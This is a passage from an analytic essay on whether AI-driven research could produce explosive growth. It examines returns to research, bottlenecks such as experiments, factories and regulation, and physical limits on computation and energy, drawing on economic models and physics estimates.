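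Growth may become explosive even if software doesn't pass the threshold on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

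Progress in different fields could combine to sustain runaway growth. Suppose that doubling research effort makes AI software 62 percent more efficient and chips 62 percent faster. Either improvement alone would less than double the amount of AI labor, which is too little to sustain runaway growth. But the two multiply, so together they give 2.6 times as much labor for twice the effort.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends, in which AI fully automated software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The equations reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as AI took over new tasks quickly enough. The 5 percent figure is strikingly low, but full automation of software research is a very large assumption. Some limit outside the equations would have to slow growth before the six years were up.

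People who consider an explosion likely don't necessarily expect it to go very far. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that software improvements alone had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

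### Tests of AI as a researcher

When Walsh wrote in 2016, deep learning had not improved deep learning. He thought people who expected a singularity were confusing skill at a task with the ability to get better at it. AI systems now improve some of the software that AI runs on. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes one that rewrote code used by the protein-folding program AlphaFold and made it more than 15 percent better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

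The same essay contrasts this with deeper human contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One of them, a training method called Muon, came out of original mathematical research and cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The essay compares AI to an apple picker who can reach only up to a certain height. Clearing the low branches quickly gives a burst of progress, but adding more pickers of the same height doesn't extend it.

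In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could make harder discoveries. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the work and rejected both results.

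This test covered only two papers, but the agents' failures may not fit Tadepalli's assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The agents managed six days of engineering, which is long by that standard. They fell short on the open-ended part of the research, which requires some judgments that might take an experienced scientist only an afternoon. If the last tasks left to people are hard for reasons other than length, capability could be a tighter constraint than 3.45 suggests.

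### From present systems to superintelligence

A superintelligence would pass such a test almost by definition. The failures of present systems are therefore evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but little evidence about what it would do afterwards. If a machine passed by inventing a method as good as Muon, we would know it could make one such discovery, but we still would not know how hard later ones would be.

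The estimates of β have a similar weakness, because they come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Some of the difficulty they measure comes from the limits of human researchers, who take decades to train and can't read everything. A machine without those limits might face a lower β than any estimated so far. But returns must fall as software approaches the best that its hardware can run, as Eth and Davidson accept, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

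Suppose the return starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of cumulative research. Growth would speed up nearly sevenfold over the first ten doublings, then slow, returning to its original rate after 21. The fall over the first few doublings, from 1.5 to about 1.4, would be far too small to detect with estimates whose ranges run from 0.45 to 2.52.

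## Experiments, factories and other things that thought cannot hurry

Even if machines get better at research faster than research gets harder, they could still spend most of their time waiting. A new drug has to be tested on people, and a new chip design needs a factory. If progress requires both thinking and a slow step like these, faster thinking helps little once the slow step takes up nearly all the time.

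Take a project that lasts ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. With infinitely fast thought it takes one year. That is a tenfold speed-up, and faster thinking can add nothing more. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction w of the original time and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

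1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's point about algorithms uses the same arithmetic.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If waiting takes up 10 percent of a project when people do the thinking, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people finishes the project only 8 percent faster than one that thinks a hundred times faster. But shortening the wait also becomes much more valuable as thinking speeds up. Halving it saves six months of a ten-year project at human speed, and doubles the speed of the project once thought takes no time.

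Like Ord's minimum generation time, this limit applies only to speed. Change can continue at the faster pace for as long as there are projects left to do.

### The "simple resistive term"

Gregory Benford made the broadest version of this objection in Hanson's 1998 discussion. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such a term always exists. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that raced ahead. That group would also have to deal with everyone else if it wanted physical power.

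Mathematically, this is true of only some resistive terms. If A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.1A², it reaches infinity in year 10. Subtracting a resistance of 0.05A cancels half of the initial growth but only delays the infinity until about year 14. A resistance of 0.001A³ is almost unnoticeable at first, but it makes A level off at 100, where it exactly cancels the growth. So the resistance has to increase faster than the growth does as A rises, and Benford gave no reason to think it would.

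Michael Nielsen replied on the email list that interruptions might be only temporary and a superintelligence might find a way around them. He thought Benford's claim needed more evidence. He seems right about that, although economists have since developed a more careful version of the claim.

### When one thing can't replace another

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products get cheap. The slow industries then make up more of the economy and hold back its growth.

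How much experiments and factories hold back technological change depends on how well other inputs can substitute for them. A cook who runs out of butter can often use oil, but no amount of flour makes up for not having an oven. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually caps output, however plentiful the other becomes, but at 1 or above there is no such cap.

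To see how much the number matters, let T be the amount of thinking and W the amount of some slow input, both starting at 1. A standard formula for output is

(0.9T^ρ + 0.1W^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ (rho) is −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula becomes the one for the ten-year project. The table shows the factor by which output rises if thinking increases and the slow input doesn't.

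| Elasticity | A million times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 900,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 250,000 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 3,700 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Suppose slow inputs such as experiments start with a 10% share in research, and the elasticity of substitution between them and thought is constant. If the elasticity is 0.8, the slow inputs are a bottleneck, but unlimited thought can still raise output ten-thousandfold. If it is 0.2, unlimited thought can't even double output. Nobody knows the elasticity for research by a superintelligence, so showing that some slow input is essential settles much less than either side tends to assume.

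Aghion and colleagues think elasticities below 1 are the natural case. In their model, a higher value would produce explosive growth from accumulating machines alone, even without AI, and that hasn't happened. This is decent evidence about how well past machines replaced human researchers, but weaker evidence about how well an extremely capable machine could make up for a shortage of laboratories.

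They also point out that computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth didn't accelerate. If a superintelligence can speed up innovation in physical work, they argue, output explodes along with intelligence. But if some essential physical process can't improve much, output may hardly grow, even with unlimited intelligence.

More recent estimates along these lines are low. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model to the history of American automation and found that growth would accelerate over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output would be 4 percent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that slow down everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why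 Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take these links.

But a model based on past automation mostly describes the period before superintelligence. The weak links left after that would be physical or social, and it makes more sense to look at those one at a time.

### Laboratories and clinics

In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorized it that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, so a superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved very little time.

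Max More, a philosopher who took part in Hanson's discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

People can shorten some waits by working in parallel. The vaccine took a record eleven months because companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers and needed a certain number of them to fall ill, so twice as many volunteers would have produced those cases in roughly half the time. But a larger trial could not have sped up what happens inside the body. The two injections still had to be four weeks apart, and nobody could have measured in 2020 how much protection would remain in 2022.

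Forethought suggests that machines could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research choosing the most useful experiments and analyzing the results. They could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, for example in biochemistry and materials science. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which would have taken laboratories an enormous amount of work to measure, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Simulation works well where earlier experiments have supplied the necessary facts, and they often haven't for a new kind of drug or material.

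Forethought also argues that the slowest field can't hold back progress as a whole, because overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stopped advancing, mathematics and computer science could make up for them. That's true if progress is measured by counting discoveries, but more discoveries in mathematics don't give a patient the cancer drug they are waiting for.

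Forethought's estimate depends on the same question of substitution. Forethought estimates that a thousandfold increase in AI research effort over ten years would bring a century of progress in that decade, and it raises the requirement to ten-thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The adjustment works only if extra thinking can make up for the delays. Another tenfold increase in effort would add nothing if research has already reached the kind of cap shown in the table.

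### Factories and chip plants

Slow chip production is a particular problem because a superintelligence would itself run on chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Even in a finished plant, a wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to process.

Simpler factories take less time to build. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production.

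They also looked for the parts that would run out first. The world makes more than enough cameras and batteries, but it is short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would cap production of humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output of 16,000. They find it plausible that, if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories would be making five to ten million a year by the end of 2030, which is still tiny compared with the world's three billion or more workers.

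Wars offer some evidence about how much urgency can speed up production. American production of fighter planes was growing by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. But the United States still needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and mostly set aside the possibility that robots could help build robots.

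### Robots that build robots

If robots could do factory work, they could make possible an industrial explosion, in which automated factories make the machines for more automated factories and output grows faster and faster. Today a company that doubled its number of factories would soon run out of people to work in them. Factories that made robots could supply their own workforce.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this would go. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings each one uses. He then replaces human workers with robots and chips and uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the economy can expand. In his model, physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction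 delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to replace what they had.

To grow, the economy has to copy the steel mills, power stations and machine tools that robots need, as well as the robots themselves. Growth would therefore be much slower than one would expect from the robots alone, even though a $30,000 robot that did $30 of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

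Binder expects the whole economy's first doubling to take longer, several years, because there are so few robots today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two.

The doubling time might later fall as manufacturers learned from experience. Forethought notes that the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price halved with about every two doublings of capacity. If a robot economy's doubling time started at one year and shrank at the same rate per doubling, the growth equation would give infinite output in under four years, so something else would have to slow growth before then.

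Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. An economy that doubled every year by copying its 2017 machines would grow very fast without technological change in the usual sense. Such growth matters here because the physical inputs to research could multiply as well. Ten yearly doublings would provide a thousand times as many laboratories and chip plants, but these still couldn't make a five-year drug trial finish in one year.

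Binder's result is also quite different from Jones and Tonetti's because they estimate the value of output as automation gradually spreads, whereas Binder counts physical goods once machines can do all the work needed to make them. When goods become very cheap, their quantity can rise enormously while their measured value rises much less.

### Energy and materials

Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, as he expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to about two years.

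Energy also limits how fast an economy can grow. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so in ten days it produces as much energy as it took to make. If all that energy went into making more panels, their number could double about once a week. An economy that ran on these panels could not keep growing faster than that, even if nothing else limited it. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, which would allow a doubling about every eight months.

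Neither the cost of ore nor the payback time of a solar panel stops growth. The limit on how much heat the Earth can shed might eventually do so, but it is a physical cap on growth rather than a delay.

### Permission and habit

In More's view, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, which would slow it to something closer to their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganize around the computers. This comparison probably exaggerates the delay for a superintelligence, which could do much of the reorganizing itself. But it would still have to wait for legislatures to vote and for people to consent to medical trials.

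Binder accepts that regulation would slow things down but thinks a complete stop would be very hard to maintain. If one American state forbade the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and a country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. His argument is strongest for factories, which can move, and weaker for drugs, because a company that tests a drug abroad still needs approval to sell it at home. Without a worldwide ban, laws and habits seem more likely to produce large differences between countries and industries than a general halt.

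### The missing half of the debate

Most of this evidence concerns factories and output, and there is much less on how long any particular future technology would take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly studied how hard it would be to build the things AI is supposed to build, such as molecular machines or a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A claim that these would arrive within a year or two of automated research depends on both how capable AI becomes and how hard they are to build.

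Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it exactly, stating assumptions about the number and abilities of the AI workers, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. Biological comparisons are more common. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that some physical things can copy themselves that fast but is weak evidence about machines.

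Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody knows what a superintelligence would do by saying that a forecaster can start with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion cleverer AIs could too. This is a good way to set a lower limit on what superintelligence could do, but it can't set an upper limit, because there might be shortcuts that none of the billion experts would find.

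Engineers have sometimes worked out what a technology could do long before it was built. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it selected successful examples and that the record might look much worse if failed attempts were included. The existing calculations have a similar weakness. Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood".

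### Slow inputs and fixed ones

A bottleneck could end technological change, rather than just slow it, mainly if the scarce input cannot grow. Factories, chip plants and power stations take time to build, but each can help build more, so they limit how fast change can go but give no reason to expect it to stop.

Human labor could limit output if some essential task has to stay with people. Binder considers an economy where people must still do one task in 20. If all workers moved to those tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. Binder expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. If they couldn't, output would level off, however quickly everything else improved.

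Incentives could have a similar effect. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people have to do the second. If the next innovation arrives almost at once, nobody can profit from finishing the current one, so people stop trying and growth tapers off. But this requires both an unavoidable human step and a reliance on private profit to fund innovation, and superintelligence might well remove either.

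Experiments could also bring change close to a stop if each discovery required a longer wait than the last. If thought took no time, the first project needed one year of experiments, and each later project needed 10 percent more than the one before, the 26th project would take more than ten years, and the original tenfold speed-up would be gone. Particle physics already looks a bit like this. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters announced its discovery in 2012, after building a 27-kilometer accelerator. The proposed successor would be about 91 kilometers around and wouldn't start operating until the 2040s. But drug trials don't inherently get longer with each discovery, and faster computers have shortened many other experiments.

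## The limits set by physics

A superintelligence could build more laboratories and factories, but the matter and energy available to build and run them would be limited. It would also need computers to run on, and physicists have worked out limits that apply to computers of any design. These limits make it very likely that growth in computation will end. When it ends depends on how far computation is from the limits and how fast it grows.

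### Heat, energy and light

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. A colder computer would need less energy, but on Earth, refrigerating it would use at least as much energy as the cold saved. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, about 35,000 times Landauer's limit.

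The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. When a computer resets a bit, the difference between 0 and 1 must therefore pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

An operation that loses no information doesn't have to use this energy. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps, as long as it keeps its intermediate results and later undoes the steps that produced them.

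In principle, then, computing requires no minimum energy per step. In practice every machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the record of what went wrong, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that the energy required still grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however rare the errors are, though it can be very small. With one error in a million steps, the machine would erase nearly 50,000 times less information than if it erased a bit at every step.

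Other limits apply even to a reversible computer. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and from this Lloyd derived a maximum number of operations per second for a computer with energy E:

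2E / πħ

The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the laptop could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. With W distinguishable states, it can store log₂ W bits, or about 2 × 10^31.

To reach its full memory, Lloyd's hypothetical laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd gives a maximum of about 10^40 operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter, which is still far beyond anything engineers know how to build.

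*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum systems that can perform any number of operations in about the time that Lloyd's reasoning allows for flipping a single bit. Energy alone therefore doesn't limit computing speed. A valid limit also needs assumptions about how densely a computer can pack information and how fast signals can travel. This makes the figure of 5 × 10^50 less secure, but it doesn't suggest that a real computer could be infinitely fast.

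Signals cannot travel faster than the speed of light, c, so a signal needs at least d/c seconds to cross a distance d. Crossing the ultimate laptop takes about a third of a nanosecond, and each of the laptop's bits could flip a few billion times in that time. Crossing a computer the size of the Earth would take about 0.04 seconds. A bigger computer can do more total work, but signals take longer to travel between its parts, which is a problem for any task whose steps depend on earlier ones.

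Reversible computing is still subject to these limits. A reversible step can return its energy afterwards, but it needs that energy while it runs. A reversible computer also needs physical states for its memory, and its signals can't travel faster than light.

### How much room is left

Lloyd estimated that the computers of 2000 were about 40 orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would close the gap in 250 years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes a more practical estimate of how much further effective compute could grow, counting only the energy that people could collect and including better software.

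| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, then 4 to 10 from better data and algorithms | about 12 |
| Chip technology | From 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule | about 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times as much energy | about 5 |
| Chip production in space | A billion times more energy again, from all the Sun's light | about 9 |

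The total is about 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth. If all the Sun's output were used, chip production would contribute 14 orders of magnitude instead of 5, raising the total to about 32.

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, five orders of magnitude more. GPT-6 didn't exist in March 2025, so Forethought guessed its size by supposing that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. It also assumed that one operation in GPT-6 would be about as useful as one in a brain. The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are also a guess, based on how little of their lives people spend studying and on the biological constraints under which brains evolved. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the figure of 12 is the midpoint.

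The chip figure starts from Landauer's limit, which is well established, and divides it by the number of bits that one operation erases, which Forethought assumes is ten. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one must lose about eight bits, and Forethought adds a little for the intermediate steps. Ten is optimistic, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, and a design that erased only ten bits would have to do most of its work reversibly. If an operation erased a thousand bits, the room for improvement would shrink by two orders of magnitude. A fully reversible design, however, could exceed Forethought's figure.

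Either way, chipmakers would have to abandon present methods. Forethought cites an estimate that these methods can improve only about 200-fold. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (Frank and Shukla, 2021) also reports growing concern that conventional chips are approaching firm limits to their efficiency.

The production figures come from simple arithmetic on today's energy use. AI chips used perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, so their share could grow about a hundredfold before AI used a large part of the supply. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

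Forethought calls this a "rough research note". It leaves out laws and other human constraints, and warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches the physical limits. The totals are best read as a guess at the scale of what physics allows.

### Turning room into time

An order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, so 32 orders of magnitude are about 106 doublings. The table shows how long the room for growth would last at three steady rates.

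| What improves | Doublings | One every two years | One a year | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 80 years | 40 years | 3.3 years |
| Software and chip technology | 60 | 120 years | 60 years | 5 years |
| Everything, with energy on Earth | 76 | 153 years | 76 years | 6.4 years |
| Everything, with all the Sun's output | 106 | 213 years | 106 years | 8.9 years |

The faster change is, the sooner it reaches its physical limit. If superintelligence doubled effective compute every month, the doublings should end within about nine years, unless Forethought's figures are far too low. This is the best physical argument that change might stop soon after superintelligence appears, but it works only if change is extraordinarily fast before then. In the last two rows, the time needed to build factories and solar collectors would probably prevent such speed. Software improvements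 don't have to wait for this construction, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow them.

The growth rate matters more than the amount of room left to grow in estimating when growth will end, just as it does in estimating when superintelligence will arrive. If Forethought's total is a thousand times too high, growth ends only ten doublings earlier.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply the same reasoning to energy in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. If energy use grows at a steady annual rate r, it reaches a limit in k/r years, where k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to current use. For the Sun's whole output, k is about 30.6. That gives roughly 1,000 years at 3 percent growth a year and 200 years at 15 percent, the recent growth rate of data centers' electricity use.

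The formula is right, but the 15 percent case applies this rate to all the energy the world uses, and data centers use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Starting from data centers' consumption instead would postpone every limit by about 40 years. That delay is small compared with 200 years but large for closer limits.

### Waste heat

The nearest of these limits is the temperature of the Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can get rid of only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, balances the heat coming in against the heat going out:

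absorbed sunlight + human energy use = AσT⁴

A is the Earth's surface area, and σ (sigma) is a constant of nature. Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, close to its historical rate, which multiplies it by ten every century. By this equation, plus an allowance for greenhouse gases, waste heat would warm the planet by less than 0.1°C after one century, 0.7°C after two, 6°C after three and 50°C after four. The surface would reach the boiling point of water a few decades later.

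Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15 percent a year would bring temperatures to boiling point in 67 years, or in a little over a century if the calculation started from data centers alone. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that even growth of about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

Murphy presents this to show that such growth can't continue, not as a forecast. More efficient machines would get more computing out of the same energy, but the limit on total energy use would remain. That limit also depends on the source of the energy, because solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, while fusion adds new heat. If Forethought's 3,000-fold increase came from fusion instead of sunlight, Murphy's equation implies warming of more than 20°C.

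The obvious way around the limit is to move the computers into space. Waste heat would still limit industry on Earth, but growth in space could continue until it needed all of the Sun's output. Reaching that point would take about 1,300 years on Murphy's figures, or about 44 years at one doubling a year.

### Beyond the Solar System

Once a civilization is using all the Sun's light, it needs other stars to keep growing. As Sandberg pointed out, the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. If there are n stars in each unit of volume, the number reached after t years is at most

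(4/3)πn(ct)³

Any steady exponential eventually outgrows the number of stars a civilization can reach. If stars are evenly spread, the civilization must expand its radius by 26 percent to double that number. Even at the speed of light, this takes at least 260 years starting from a radius of 1,000 light-years, and 2,600 years starting from 10,000. Growth in our galaxy is slower still, because most of its stars lie in a disk only about a thousand light-years thick. Past that distance, the number within reach grows more like the square of time.

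Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the speed of light begins to limit growth. To keep its energy supply growing at a rate r, a civilization of radius R has to expand at a speed of rR/3, which reaches the speed of light, c, when R is 3c/r. That radius is 100 light-years for growth of 3 percent a year, and 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star, for one doubling a year. A civilization doubling its energy supply every year would therefore reach the limit almost as soon as it left the Solar System. After that, its energy supply could grow only with the cube of time, which is slower.

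The expansion of the universe limits even this slower growth. Distant galaxies are moving away from us at an accelerating rate, and many are already out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that a civilization starting today could never affect anything more than 16.5 billion light-years away. That region contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can now see. In about 150 billion years, our small group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others.

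In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a limit on all future computing. They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, converting matter into radiation and beaming the energy home. The universe's accelerating expansion would limit the energy collected to about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. It would also fill space with faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and a computer couldn't stay colder than that without using energy. Dividing the total energy by kT ln 2 at this temperature gives a maximum of about 1.35 × 10^120 bits that anyone could ever process.

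That is about 400 doublings, so Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. At one doubling a month, the limit would be 33 years. Even a civilization with the best possible access to the universe would therefore run out of doublings in a historically short time. Steady exponential growth would end much earlier than either limit, because the speed of light means that collecting the energy would take billions of years.

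Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes a similar argument about the economy. If world output grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He adds that output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years, before reaching the same limit.

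Those last figures also leave out the time it takes to reach the atoms. In 250 years, light from the Sun can reach only about a quarter of a million stars, which is about 18 doublings from a single star. But Karnofsky doesn't need precise figures to show that growth rates people consider normal can't last even as long as farming has existed. He thinks growth could slow, collapse or first become much faster.

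### More value from the same energy

One reply to Karnofsky is that people can become better off without using more atoms or energy, as when they read a better novel printed on the same amount of paper. He answered in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021) that growth on this scale would require almost unimaginable changes, perhaps even a redesign of human experience.

There is a lot of room for better arrangements of the same material. There are far more possible one-megabyte texts than atoms in the universe, and the number of such texts has about 2.4 million digits. Finding better ones could keep a superintelligence busy for a very long time. But a huge number of possibilities doesn't mean the best one is far more valuable than the others. Growth of 2 percent a year for 8,200 years would need something 10^70 times as valuable as what people have today, and it is hard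 to see what that would be.

Murphy objects to the reply on economic grounds. If energy use stopped growing while the whole economy kept growing tenfold every century, physical goods that started as half of the economy would fall to 5 percent of it after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, even though everyone would need them and their supply would be fixed. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price.

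This is a reasonable objection to endless growth in the money value of output. It has little bearing on technology, and Murphy accepts that innovation could continue after the economy stops growing. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) even thinks an economy run by superintelligent machines could keep raising its output without using more resources, for example by trading online services, though he doubts people would benefit.

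In computation, efficiency gains only delay the end of runaway change. Better software and chips can get more out of each joule, but Forethought's estimate already includes about 18 orders of magnitude of improvement from them. Other technologies have less room to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and that LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

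### If physics turns out to be wrong

All these limits depend on our current understanding of physics. Vinge remarked that some supposedly immutable barriers might be misconceptions, and the history of computing offers a good example. In 1949 von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat, but Landauer and Bennett later showed that reversible operations need not.

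But new physics can also make limits tighter. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life might think forever in an expanding universe by using energy more and more slowly. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and this acceleration produces Krauss and Starkman's bound. Their bound would be much stricter if the acceleration increased over time, and might not hold at all if it faded away. Ord gives a similar warning about his own figures. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about civilizations in the far future, describes deliberately changing the expansion as unlikely to be possible.

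Kurzweil estimated that our universe could support about 10^90 calculations a second, but suggested that intelligence might exceed any finite level by creating or colonizing other universes. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, an earlier paper by Krauss and Starkman, also mentions new "baby universes" as a possible escape from the limits it describes. Krauss and Starkman still thought it implausible that material life could last forever in any universe.

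Nobody knows how to make a universe or send anything into one. Even if a superintelligence learned how, a second universe like ours would provide only one more doubling. To keep doubling its resources every year, a civilization would have to double its number of universes every year. Nobody can prove this is impossible, since the physics is unknown, but the possibility is a very weak reason to expect endless growth.

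### How far above people the limits lie

All of these limits are far above the human level. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, or roughly 10^15 a second over about 30 years. At Forethought's ceiling for chips, 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, a computer running on the world's present electricity supply could do as much computing as 10^17 brains, more than ten million for every person alive. Using all the Sun's light, it could match about 10^31 brains. Other estimates of the brain's computing power differ from Forethought's by several orders of magnitude, which is too little to close these gaps.

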